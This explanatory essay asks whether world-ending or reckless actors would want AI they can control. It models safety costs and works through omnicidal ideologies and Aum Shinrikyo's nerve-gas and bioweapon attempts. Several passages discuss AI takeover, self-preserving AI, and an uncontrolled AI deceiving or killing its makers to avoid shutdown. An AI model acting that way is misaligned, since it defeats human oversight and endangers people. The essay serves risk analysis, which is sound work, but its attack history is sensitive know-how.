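# Apocalyptic, nihilist and reckless actors who may not want their AI controllable

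## Why would even a hostile developer want a controllable AI, and what counts as an exception?

A common argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI from causing serious harm, holds that nearly everyone who builds a powerful AI, however hostile to others, wants to keep control of it and so would adopt safety methods that were cheap enough. If so, making safety cheap protects the world from accidents by even its worst developers. The exceptions are people and groups who might build or release a powerful AI system without wanting to keep control of it, or without taking enough care to do so. They include religious movements that hope for the end of the present world, individuals who welcome disorder, people who think AI should answer to no one, and companies or governments that underrate the danger of what they are building. How much protection cheap safety gives depends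 on who these exceptions are and what they can build.

### Control, misalignment and the cost of safety

A controllable AI does what its developer or operator intends, and they can correct it or shut it down. Other writers treat these two properties separately. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines alignment as creating or modifying an AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) documents that much of the literature gives no definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers a workable test, which is that developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

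The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions, from active loss, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. Active loss can result from unintended behaviour, which is the more common concern among researchers, or from what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls "deliberate design choices". People who do not want AI to be controllable would cause active loss through such choices.

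An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The narrower sense suits a question about what developers want. Under that definition, an AI can be uncontrollable without being misaligned. If someone builds an AI to defeat every attempt to shut it down and it succeeds, it is doing what its developer intended, even though nobody, including the developer, can correct it any longer.

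Researchers often use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" for the money, time and performance that a developer gives up to make its AI controllable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) attributes the term "safety tax" to the researcher Paul Christiano and defines it as the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Lost performance is often the main part of the tax, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), and a high enough tax can make a safety proposal useless however safe the result would be. Its example is a proposal to build nothing stronger than the AI of 2010, which many developers would ignore. The technique in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds artificially generated data to a model's ordinary training material, has a low tax because it needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general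 capabilities.

### The self-interest argument

The argument starts from the fact that hostile people have aims. A dictator may want AI to find dissidents, a criminal may want it to steal, and a terrorist group may want it to attack a government. An AI that does not do what its maker intends would serve these aims only by accident. It might leave the dissidents alone, put the stolen money out of reach or expose the group to the police. All three therefore have a reason to prefer a controllable AI, and to put some money and effort into getting one, even if they care about no one else. So if researchers make safety methods cheap enough and easy to obtain and use, developers with no goodwill will use them too.

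Even terrorist organisations, as they are usually described, would probably want an AI they can control. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of who might plant backdoors or hidden loyalties in AI systems, lists their goals as advancing a political agenda, holding territory and surviving as organisations. A group with those goals needs to exist after an attack, and it needs tools that do what it wants.

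Commercial incentives also push developers toward controllable AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long analysis of how AI systems might come to seize power, uses the example of house-cleaning robots. If engineers could not give these robots the right objectives, the likely result would be an unprofitable product rather than a large number of dead cats. Developers also want to protect their own lives. In another example from the paper, everyone who helps create a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to make sure it never gets out.

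Rivals share this interest too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls safety research an "area of mutual interest" and compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but collaborate on aviation safety information. It also states that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur. That is plausible for the companies and governments it mainly concerns, but much less so for a group that hopes for incidents.

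Commercial pressure also has a limit, because buyers and testers punish only misbehaviour they can see, and an AI may behave well throughout testing and badly after release. The central worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is that developers will find it much easier to build an AI that looks useful and obedient than one that is actually safe.

An AI that its developer can control may still harm the rest of the world, as a dictator's surveillance system could while working perfectly. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) distinguishes accidents, in which an AI acts in a way that no one intends, from misuse, and uses the term "bad principal problem" for cases where the person or group that the AI serves wants to do harm. In those cases, better alignment helps that person or group cause harm. The self-interest argument predicts only that hostile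 developers will try to keep control of their AI, not what they will do with it.

### When a developer pays for safety

Simple arithmetic makes the argument precise and shows where it can fail. Suppose a developer gains B if it keeps control of its AI and loses L if it doesn't. B and L measure what the developer itself values, which can include money, power, a cause, or its own life and the lives of people it loves. Let C be the value it gives up to use a safety measure. Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance of losing control without the measure, and q its estimate with the measure.

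Without the measure, the developer expects (1 − p)B − pL. With it, the developer expects (1 − q)B − qL − C. Subtracting the first amount from the second leaves (p − q)(B + L) − C, so the developer pays for the measure when

(p − q) × (B + L) > C

For a measure to be worth adopting, the reduction in risk the developer expects from it, multiplied by what is at stake, must exceed its cost, C. The stake is B + L because a developer that loses control both suffers the loss, L, and misses the gain, B. B + L is therefore the difference in value, to this developer, between a controlled AI and an uncontrolled one. The self-interest argument is that this difference is large for practically everyone. If so, any method that visibly cuts the risk will be worth adopting once C has fallen far enough.

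This formula simplifies by treating a company or a movement as a single mind and by assuming that decision-makers multiply probabilities by payoffs, which they seldom do. Separating what people believe from what they value is still natural. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* similarly divides the decision to deploy an AI into beliefs about whether the system is aligned and the benefits and drawbacks that the decision-makers treat as relevant, and it also warns that the result is a toy model.

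Competition mainly affects C. A developer with no rivals loses little by spending a month on safety testing, but one in a close race may lose its lead. A developer that expects an enormous gain from a controlled AI has a large B, and so more reason to protect that gain with safety measures. Ambition by itself therefore does not weaken the argument. But the same ambition is also a reason to press ahead with a risky system when adequate protection is unavailable. The formula does not capture this, because it covers only whether to adopt a safety measure, not whether to build the system in the first place.

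### Three ways for the argument to fail

Some actors want to lose control of an AI, or would not mind. Someone equally content with a loose AI and an obedient one has a B + L of zero and would pay nothing for a safety measure. Someone who prefers the AI loose has a negative B + L, because they see the supposed loss as a gain, and a larger one than control could bring. They would turn down a safety measure that cost nothing and might even pay to have one removed. People belong in this class because of their preference about control. The dictator and the criminal show that malice alone is not enough.

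Other actors want control but do not believe they could lose it. A developer who thinks p is close to zero will also think p − q is close to zero, because it sees almost no risk to reduce. A fatalist developer thinks p is high but that nothing will lower it, so q is just as high and p − q is again zero. Safety work can itself lead developers to underestimate the risk. Guest and colleagues warn that some alignment efforts may create a false sense of security, so that people skip precautions they would otherwise take. In all of these cases, the developer may have a very large stake in control, and good evidence about the risk could change its decision.

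A developer may also see the risk clearly but count only its own share of the damage, which is the L in the formula. In a catastrophe that killed or disempowered most of humanity, nearly all the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgments of 272 experts, treats this as a collective-action problem because a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the safety benefits go to society at large. The result can be what Guest and colleagues call a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to gain by deploying it but still too dangerous for society to want it deployed.

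Selfishness is less dangerous here than it is with pollution, up to a point. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* compares the problem with climate change, where the harm to an individual emitter is mostly small and delayed. A developer that loses control of a very powerful AI may die as a result, perhaps quickly. Its L is therefore large even if it cares about nobody else, and it has good reason to take safety measures that require little sacrifice, while refusing more demanding ones that society would want it to take. But people have risked their lives for power, glory, ideology and scientific discovery, and according to the same paper, some actors may knowingly accept a non-trivial, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death or permanent disempowerment.

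*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes operators who match each of these failures and might deliberately deploy self-preserving AI, meaning AI with a goal of keeping itself running. Some might not understand how large the risk is. Others might decide, by their "own personal calculus", that the economic or malicious impact of a superintelligent AI that copies itself is worth the risk. People who want superintelligent entities to replace humanity might find releasing such an AI desirable in itself.

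These motives mix more than the formula suggests. Bengio and colleagues cite motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what suits one's interests, as a reason people pursue superintelligent AI without a strong case that it is safe. A developer who stands to make a fortune has an incentive to persuade itself that p is small, so an underestimate driven by greed can look like an honest mistake. Bengio and colleagues also mention well-intentioned people who might give an AI a drive to preserve itself only because they want to interact with something more human-like. These people want neither catastrophe nor profit, and they may never think of this as giving up control.

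Bengio and colleagues list possibilities without estimating how many such operators exist, and they cite an earlier overview of AI risks for the people who want humanity replaced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers similar ground more cautiously. It lists malicious intent and the belief that less human control would be desirable, and adds that emotional attachment to AI systems might lead some people to seek to remove restrictions for ethical reasons. It also describes significant uncertainty about how common these motives are and whether people with them could direct a future AI to undermine human control.

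### Why a few exceptions could matter

In a weakest-link problem, the least careful capable actor determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, stated the general rule for weakest-link public goods, which is that everyone receives only the smallest amount any member of the community provides.

If one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the share of developers who accept the self-interest argument is the wrong measure of the risk. Even if a thousand developers adopted a cheap safety method, one capable group that did not could still endanger the world. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the business interests of AI companies, warning that one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry.

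The problem probably gets worse over time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that once some developers can build a dangerous kind of AI, more and more of them will become able to do so unless someone actively prevents it. A larger group will vary more in its beliefs, values and incentives, so it is more likely to include someone who is overconfident, unusually tolerant of risk or indifferent to harm. The paper's examples are mostly developers who misjudge the danger or discount other people's losses. People who want to lose control would be an additional group, and probably a much smaller one.

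However, AI is not a pure weakest-link case. The dyke rule assumes that nobody can make up for a low wall, but careful developers might detect, contain or defend against a dangerous AI, especially if it is weaker than their own. Social responsibility also correlates to some degree with access to talent and resources, which would tend to keep the strongest systems away from the least responsible actors. So the word "capable" in the definition is important. A person who would gladly release an uncontrollable AI, but can neither build nor obtain a dangerous one, does not lower anyone's safety.

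## Does wanting to destroy the world mean wanting an uncontrollable AI?

Most doctrines that call for destroying the world also call for something to survive, such as a chosen community or a living planet, and an AI that nobody directs would be a poor way to achieve that. So people who want the world to end are a less clear exception to the self-interest argument than they seem, even though an AI that escapes and kills people might appear to give them what they want. The people most likely to be indifferent to control are those who want everyone dead and don't mind how it happens, though even their indifference depends on what they believe an uncontrolled AI would do.

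### Why people want to destroy the world

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask why a group or individual outside government might try to cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They judge success extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, but identify three ideologies that could lead a group to try.

Believers in cathartic utopianism think a corrupt world has to end before a better one can begin. One example of this violent form of millenarian belief is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Many believers expect a select few to survive and rebuild, while others accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain. The danger comes from activists who think they must bring about the end themselves, while more passive believers prepare and wait for it.

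Extreme environmentalists think humanity, or at least industrial civilisation, must disappear so that other species can flourish. The manifesto of one such group, the Gaia Liberation Front, describes humans as an alien species and a cancer. Strong negative utilitarianism, the moral theory that reducing suffering matters above all else, could make ending human life seem altruistic. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no group that had openly adopted this theory.

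Individuals can also want to destroy the world without any ideology. Severe depression or trauma might lead someone to want a murder-suicide that includes all of humanity, and a person with delusions might believe they have been told to end the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want humanity gone. Groups are harder to form because nearly all their members need to share the motive, which takes a doctrine they can pass on. Kallenborn and Ackerman find this reassuring, since a lone person would have much more trouble than a group causing harm on that scale.

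*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) adds that anyone who deliberately sets out to cause human extinction must be both suicidal and omnicidal, wanting everyone dead, including themselves. Torres found no notable group that was both. Aum Shinrikyo expected its own followers to survive. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group, killed themselves together, but they wanted to leave the Earth and did not try to kill everyone else.

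Recruitment may partly explain this pattern. A doctrine that promises its followers a place among the survivors is probably easier to spread than one that promises them nothing. A group that makes this promise has reason to want a weapon it can control, because the weapon must spare its followers.

### What each motive requires of an AI

The outcome that someone wants largely determines how much control they need. The last two columns below are inferences from the aims.

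| Motive | Outcome wanted | How an uncontrolled AI could disappoint | Need for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing the world for a chosen few | Most people dead, followers alive, Earth habitable | It kills the followers too | High |
| Renewal beyond physical life | All physical life ended | It leaves people alive | Depends on the doctrine and on beliefs about AI |
| Saving nature from humanity | Few or no humans, other species flourishing | It destroys the natural world | High |
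| Ending industrial civilisation | People alive without modern technology | It expands industry | High |
| Ending suffering | As little suffering as possible | It creates more suffering | High |
| Hatred of humanity | Everyone dead | It spares people | Depends on beliefs about AI |

RISE, a group formed in Chicago in 1971, was unusually specific about who should survive. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study that describes a manifesto kept by one member, Allen Schwandner. According to the manifesto, humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and the only way to preserve the environment was to kill everyone except a small group who would live in harmony with nature. Schwandner reportedly had eight couples in mind to repopulate the Earth.

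The members were college students who planned an attack using disease. According to Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, they first targeted the entire world population and later the residents of five states around Chicago. They abandoned the attack in 1972 after their cultures were discovered, and the two main perpetrators fled to Cuba.

RISE needed a weapon that would kill almost everybody but spare sixteen particular people and leave the planet fit to live on. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that making the Earth uninhabitable would have defeated the group's purpose. Disease suited the plan fairly well, because a human disease leaves most other species alone and a group can try to protect its own members. To use an AI instead, a group like RISE would have needed one it could control. The AI would have had to follow detailed instructions about whom and what to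 spare, and keep following them for years, since the survivors would be living alongside it.

The change of target complicates this conclusion. Killing the residents of five states would not have achieved what the manifesto called for, because most of humanity would have survived. RISE seems to have been willing to scale back its goal to fit the weapon it had. Another group might likewise settle for an AI it could not fully control if it could get no other.

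Other radical environmentalists have wanted a weapon that would kill only humans. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal* that called for research on a virus to eliminate humans, but insisted that nobody should release one unless it was absolutely specific to our species. An uncontrolled AI might do the opposite of what these environmentalists wanted, sparing humans while destroying the rest of nature. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that an AI that had seized power would need fewer resources to keep humans alive than to preserve the Earth's environment. An AI with only a slight preference for sparing people might put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere.

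Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who wanted to end modern technology and bring down industrial society, would have had a different objection to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It would be the most advanced product of the technology he opposed, and if it escaped human control, it might build far more industry than people ever had.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers mostly discuss negative utilitarianism in order to reject its implication that someone could have a duty to destroy humanity. Karl Popper had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied by imagining a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce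 suffering. Under the theory, the ruler therefore has a duty to use it.

Smart thought such an act would obviously be wicked, and offered this "benevolent world-exploder" as an objection to the theory. The philosopher Knutsson calls the objection the world destruction argument and traces it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who used it in 1955 against his own form of consequentialism.

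An uncontrolled AI would differ from this weapon in almost every respect that matters to the argument. It might not act quickly or painlessly, and according to the Redwood Research notes, some people might survive into conditions as bad as death or worse. More importantly, the AI would still exist afterwards. Smart remarks that someone contemplating a benevolent world-exploder has no long run to worry about, because nobody is left to suffer. A superintelligence that outlived humanity would make the long run a concern again.

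*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2014), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that a rogue AI would probably colonise the galaxy and might not value preventing suffering. If it created minds that could suffer, they might far outnumber all the people who have ever lived. A negative utilitarian who released such an AI to end human suffering could therefore cause much more suffering.

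Tomasik leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would produce more suffering overall. People with obedient AI could also spread through space and cause suffering there. A negative utilitarian might therefore prefer an AI that nobody controls to one that serves people with other values, and might even want to sabotage those people's safety work. But the same person could still want control over an AI of their own, because they could direct it to prevent suffering instead of gambling on whatever goals it happened to have. Tomasik presents AI safety as a field where people with different values can cooperate to mutual benefit, and does not recommend sabotage.

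### A weapon with its own aims

Torres argues that a catastrophe needs both an agent and a tool. An engineered pandemic, for example, needs someone to engineer it. Writers on existential risk had paid close attention to the tools and very little to the people who might use them. To identify the dangerous people, Torres imagines that every citizen has access to a doomsday button and asks who would press it. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, plausibly would have. Kaczynski plausibly would have too, if the button destroyed civilisation.

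This is a good test of motive, but it assumes control. The button and the weapon in Smart's example both work as intended every time. Someone who would press the button would use a reliable means of destruction, but they might still turn down one that could spare their enemies or do something else entirely.

Torres distinguishes narrow AI, which can serve as somebody's tool, from AI with at least human-level intelligence, which is an agent that makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. Anyone who releases an uncontrolled superintelligence therefore relies on a second agent, and their plan works only if that agent's actions happen to produce the result they intended.

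A developer could deliberately make the AI hostile. Torres would count the programmers who did this as dangerous agents, even though the AI would do the killing. But giving an AI the right kind of hostility is also an alignment problem. In one of Torres's examples, an AI with the goal of eliminating human sadness might exterminate humanity, or it might implant electrodes in people's brains and keep them alive in helpless pleasure. A negative utilitarian might accept either outcome, but someone who hated humanity would consider the second a failure.

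*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or no one. In its fictional scenario about individuals, terrorists use simulated worlds to train themselves and their AI systems for a coordinated global attack. They carry out the attack only after rehearsing until they have dealt with the likely points of failure. Although the terrorists want everyone dead, their plan relies on the AI behaving in the real attack as it did in rehearsal.

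Critch and Tsimerman list several motives for these terrorists, including revenge for past evils and a wish to end suffering. Some see killing everyone as the ultimate expression of their own power. They would presumably want the killing to be their own act, which it would not be if an AI killed for its own reasons. Others want to give AI a fresh start without humans. They may need much less control, because an independent AI could be exactly what they want.

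The taxonomy does not separate disasters in which people keep control of an AI from those in which they lose it. When a scenario fits more than one category, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to whichever comes first in their list, and individuals come before AI. If someone released an uncontrolled AI hoping it would kill everyone, the case would belong under individuals even if the AI later formed its own intention to kill. The same category would cover a small group that meant to kill others but spare its own members, then lost control of its AI and died along with everyone else.

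### When someone wants everyone dead

Someone who wants every human dead, including themselves, and doesn't care what happens afterwards has no reason to control an AI to protect survivors or the planet. They still have a reason to want control if an uncontrolled AI might fail to kill everyone.

The Redwood Research notes suggest that wanting to destroy the world might mean wanting an uncontrollable AI. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He attributes most of that chance to industrial expansion, which could make the Earth unliveable as a side effect, and less to AI systems that actively want to kill people or kill them to secure power. If an AI had almost all the power in the world, keeping people alive would probably slow its expansion by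 less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Even a very weak preference for human survival might then be enough to prevent extinction from industrial expansion.

Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Taken at face value, though, they mean that an omnicidal person who unleashed a rogue AI would fail about three times in four, even if the AI took over. The AI might also fail to take over, and a failed attempt could kill many people but leave humanity alive and on its guard.

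An uncontrolled AI might also act against the group that built it. Its makers would know where it was running and how to switch it off, so they would be an early threat to any AI that wanted to keep operating. It might kill them, deceive them or report them to the police. People who were ready to die might not mind being killed first, but they would lose the chance to correct the AI or try something else.

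All of this carries little weight with someone who thinks that a misaligned superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that there is more than one sufficient reason to expect this outcome. One is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the first would have a motive to get rid of them because the second might become a rival. The essay answers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows by pointing to the dramatic fall in the horse population after the invention of the car.

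A commenter on Greenblatt's notes likewise put the chance that such an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues, more optimistically, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

An omnicidal person's view of this dispute affects what they would pay for control. Suppose they place a value V on human extinction. Let s be the chance, in their estimate, that an AI under their control would bring it about, and u the chance that an uncontrolled one would. In the earlier condition for adopting a safety measure, (p − q) × (B + L) > C, the gain from control, B, becomes sV. The loss, L, becomes −uV, because losing control still leaves them some chance of getting what they want. They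 will therefore pay for the measure when

(p − q) × (s − u) × V > C

Suppose such a person thinks an AI under their control would succeed 90% of the time, and accepts the 25% figure for an uncontrolled one. A measure that cut the risk of losing control from 80% to 30% would raise their overall chance of success from 38% to about 70%, so they would have a strong reason to adopt it. If they thought an uncontrolled AI would also succeed 90% of the time, the measure would not improve their chances. And if they were certain that any uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, control could only reduce their chances, and they would refuse the measure even if it were free.

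Two people with the same motive could thus make opposite decisions about safety. An omnicidal developer would have more reason to keep control of an AI given evidence that humans might survive a misaligned one, and less reason given confident predictions of extinction. Most people who make those predictions want to stop anyone from building such a system, as in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but an omnicidal reader could see them as a reason to build it.

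However, that prediction is about superintelligence. A weaker AI that escaped would be easier to contain and less likely to kill everyone by itself. Someone who wanted a weaker system's help in planning an attack would still need it to follow instructions, whatever they believed about superintelligence.

Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that terrorists could ignore guidance on aligning AI with humanity's well-being and build a superintelligence without safeguards. But *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, their shorter Irregular Warfare Initiative article based on the same work, describes a superintelligence "designed to be existentially harmful". Its designers would have to make it pursue the harm they intended.

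An off switch, by contrast, could be a liability for an omnicidal group once the AI was working as intended, because the police or a member who had second thoughts could use it. The group might therefore adopt inexpensive methods for making an AI pursue its developer's aims, but reject methods that let people correct it or shut it down.

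## What did Aum Shinrikyo want, and why did it fall short?

Aum Shinrikyo wanted the existing world destroyed, but it expected its own members to survive and rule what was left, so it is a weaker example of indifference to control than its reputation suggests. It is still the most important case on record, because it had money, trained scientists and about five years with little police interference, and it used them to try to kill people in very large numbers. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, and its two large nerve gas attacks killed just over 20 people.

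*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of the group's weapons programmes. It is the second edition of a study that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, first published in 2011. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the team, which interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, describes what the team learned about the biological weapons in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He notes that apparently nobody had questioned key members in detail about this programme before. Japanese investigators had cared more about the chemical weapons, which had killed people. The new testimony is therefore valuable, but it consists of memories of events well over a decade old.

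### From saving the world to destroying it

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist and seller of herbal remedies, started a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. By 1985 he was predicting an apocalypse, but according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he at first taught that it would not come if enough people renounced the world and reached enlightenment. Too few did. Aum demanded harsh austerities and expected committed members to leave their families, which put off most young Japanese.

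Aum's violence began inside the group. In autumn 1988 a follower died during ascetic training and its leaders hid the death. Early the next year they killed a member who planned to reveal it. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of Aum followers, along with his wife and infant son.

Asahara justified these killings with a doctrine called *poa*. The word had referred to rituals that help a dead person's spirit towards a better rebirth, but Asahara extended it to killing the living. He reasoned that someone about to betray Aum would spend aeons in hell for it, so killing them first was a kindness. Aum also taught that everyone who lived in the material world was gathering bad karma, so the same reasoning applied to nearly all of humanity. A doctor whom Asahara chose for the Sakamoto murders later said that he had felt elated to be picked.

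In February 1990 Aum ran candidates for the Japanese parliament and spent millions of dollars on the campaign. All the candidates lost badly, and the press ridiculed them. Bleek identifies this defeat as the apparent trigger for Aum's shift from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. That spring, at a seminar on the island of Ishigaki, Asahara announced that only his followers could still be saved and that everyone who rejected his teachings deserved punishment.

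The election defeat explains when Aum turned against the public better than it explains why Aum was violent. Before the election, Aum had already killed four people and taught in its 1989 books that saving everyone was impossible. The defeat gave a group that was willing to kill its critics a reason to treat the whole public as enemies.

### Followers, money and scientists

Aum had about 4,000 members in 1989 and perhaps 10,000 in Japan by 1995, around 1,100 of whom had renounced the world and lived in its communes. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a report by staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations who visited Japan after the subway attack, puts worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, mostly in Russia. The Japanese government had not publicly confirmed that figure. The difference matters little for the weapons programmes, because roughly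 a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks and murders. Ordinary followers helped to staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

Japanese officials estimated Aum's assets at over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. People who renounced the world gave the group everything they owned. Aum also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold bottles of Asahara's bathwater for $20, and collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving town. Much of the wealth was in land and buildings, so the total is a poor guide to the weapons budget, which Bleek puts only in the millions of dollars.

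The leadership was unusually well educated. Hideo Murai, the head of science and technology, had studied physics and done research at a steel company. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained as a virologist. Fumihiro Joyu, the public relations chief, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence and had been an engineer at Japan's space agency, but he took no direct part in the violence.

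### Five years of weapons programmes

Aum's first choice was botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce. In 1990 members released large amounts of what they believed was the toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill and the authorities did not notice. That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

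Asahara revived the effort in 1992, apparently on a whim. The group concentrated on anthrax and also sent members to Zaire to try to bring back the Ebola virus. In 1993 it released its anthrax from the roof of an Aum building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later. Some birds and pets may have died, but no person is known to have fallen ill. Further attempts with botulinum toxin that year also failed.

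The chemists had more success. In 1993 they made sarin, a nerve agent, and on 27 June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, near where three judges were staying. The judges were about to rule in a land case against Aum. All three fell ill, and the court postponed its decision. That December, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, members killed a man in Osaka with VX, another nerve agent.

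In March 1995 Aum's leaders learned that the police were preparing to raid the group over a kidnapping. On 18 March Asahara ordered his followers to prepare sarin for an attack on Tokyo. Two days later, during the morning rush hour, members released it on five subway trains that were due to converge on Kasumigaseki, the station beside the national police headquarters.

Counts of the dead in Tokyo differ by date. The Senate staff gave 12 in October 1995, the World Religions and Spirituality Project gives 13, and recent counts give 14. In Matsumoto, seven people died at first and an eighth victim died in 2008. Figures for the injured in Tokyo vary far more, from about 1,000 to more than 6,000, partly, it seems, because the high figures include everyone who went to a doctor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* reports that an estimated 6,000 people sought medical attention.

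### Why the programmes failed

Aum's biological weapons most likely failed because the group never had a dangerous strain of either organism. But Bleek thinks it would probably have failed even with dangerous strains, because its later steps were also crude. Aum made several independent mistakes, any of which could have prevented a working weapon. This suggests that something was wrong with the organisation as a whole.

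One problem was that rank in Aum depended on devotion to Asahara and willingness to endure ascetic practices. Endo had Asahara's trust and scientific training, but he had trained on viruses and his job was to grow bacteria. Senior disciples competed for Asahara's favour and often exaggerated the progress of their projects to him, as Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports from the study's launch. Asahara therefore set priorities with poor information about how the projects were going.

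Good information might not have helped. Aum tested its supposed toxin on mice, which were unharmed. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The group released the material anyway.

Secrecy made mistakes harder to find. Many Aum members, even near the top, seem not to have known how large the weapons effort was, and the few who did could hardly ask an outside expert to check their work. Leaders ended up driving the trucks themselves. Fear of discovery also led the group to destroy things it needed. Two weeks after the Matsumoto attack, a strange smell near Aum's main compound brought the police to the gate. They left when Aum refused to let them in, but the group apparently took apart the equipment it had used in the attack. It then had no tested means of delivery when it wanted to strike Tokyo at short notice.

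Aum also spread its efforts widely. Members looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and an earthquake machine supposedly described in Nikola Tesla's papers. They bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, acquired a Russian military helicopter, set out to make as many as 1,000 assault rifles and broke into a company's offices for information about lasers. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames "unchecked fantastical thinking", self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leaders.

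The chemical work went further partly because it depended less on practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria," Danzig said at the launch, whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe". Researchers call this hands-on skill tacit knowledge. People learn it by practice, usually beside someone who already has it, and written instructions convey it poorly. Unlike Endo, Tsuchiya had training that matched his task. Aum could also buy much of what its chemists needed on the open market, though tighter Japanese laws and policing have since made this harder.

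The sarin in the Tokyo attack was of poor quality because Aum had made it in a hurry. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that better sarin and a better method could have killed tens of thousands. That estimate assumes a level of competence that Aum never showed. At Matsumoto, the group had more time and better equipment, though a much smaller target, and killed eight people.

The group kept trying despite five years of failure, which Danzig found "striking". One reason is that its failures had so few consequences. The study describes Japanese law enforcement's pursuit of Aum as "remarkably lax", and Japanese experts told the Senate staff that this apparent immunity had encouraged worse crimes. Asahara also explained the failures by deciding that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting effort on biology. Bleek concludes that a failed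 attack may be an early sign of a more successful one, so the police should respond strongly to small offences.

### Did Aum want weapons it could not control?

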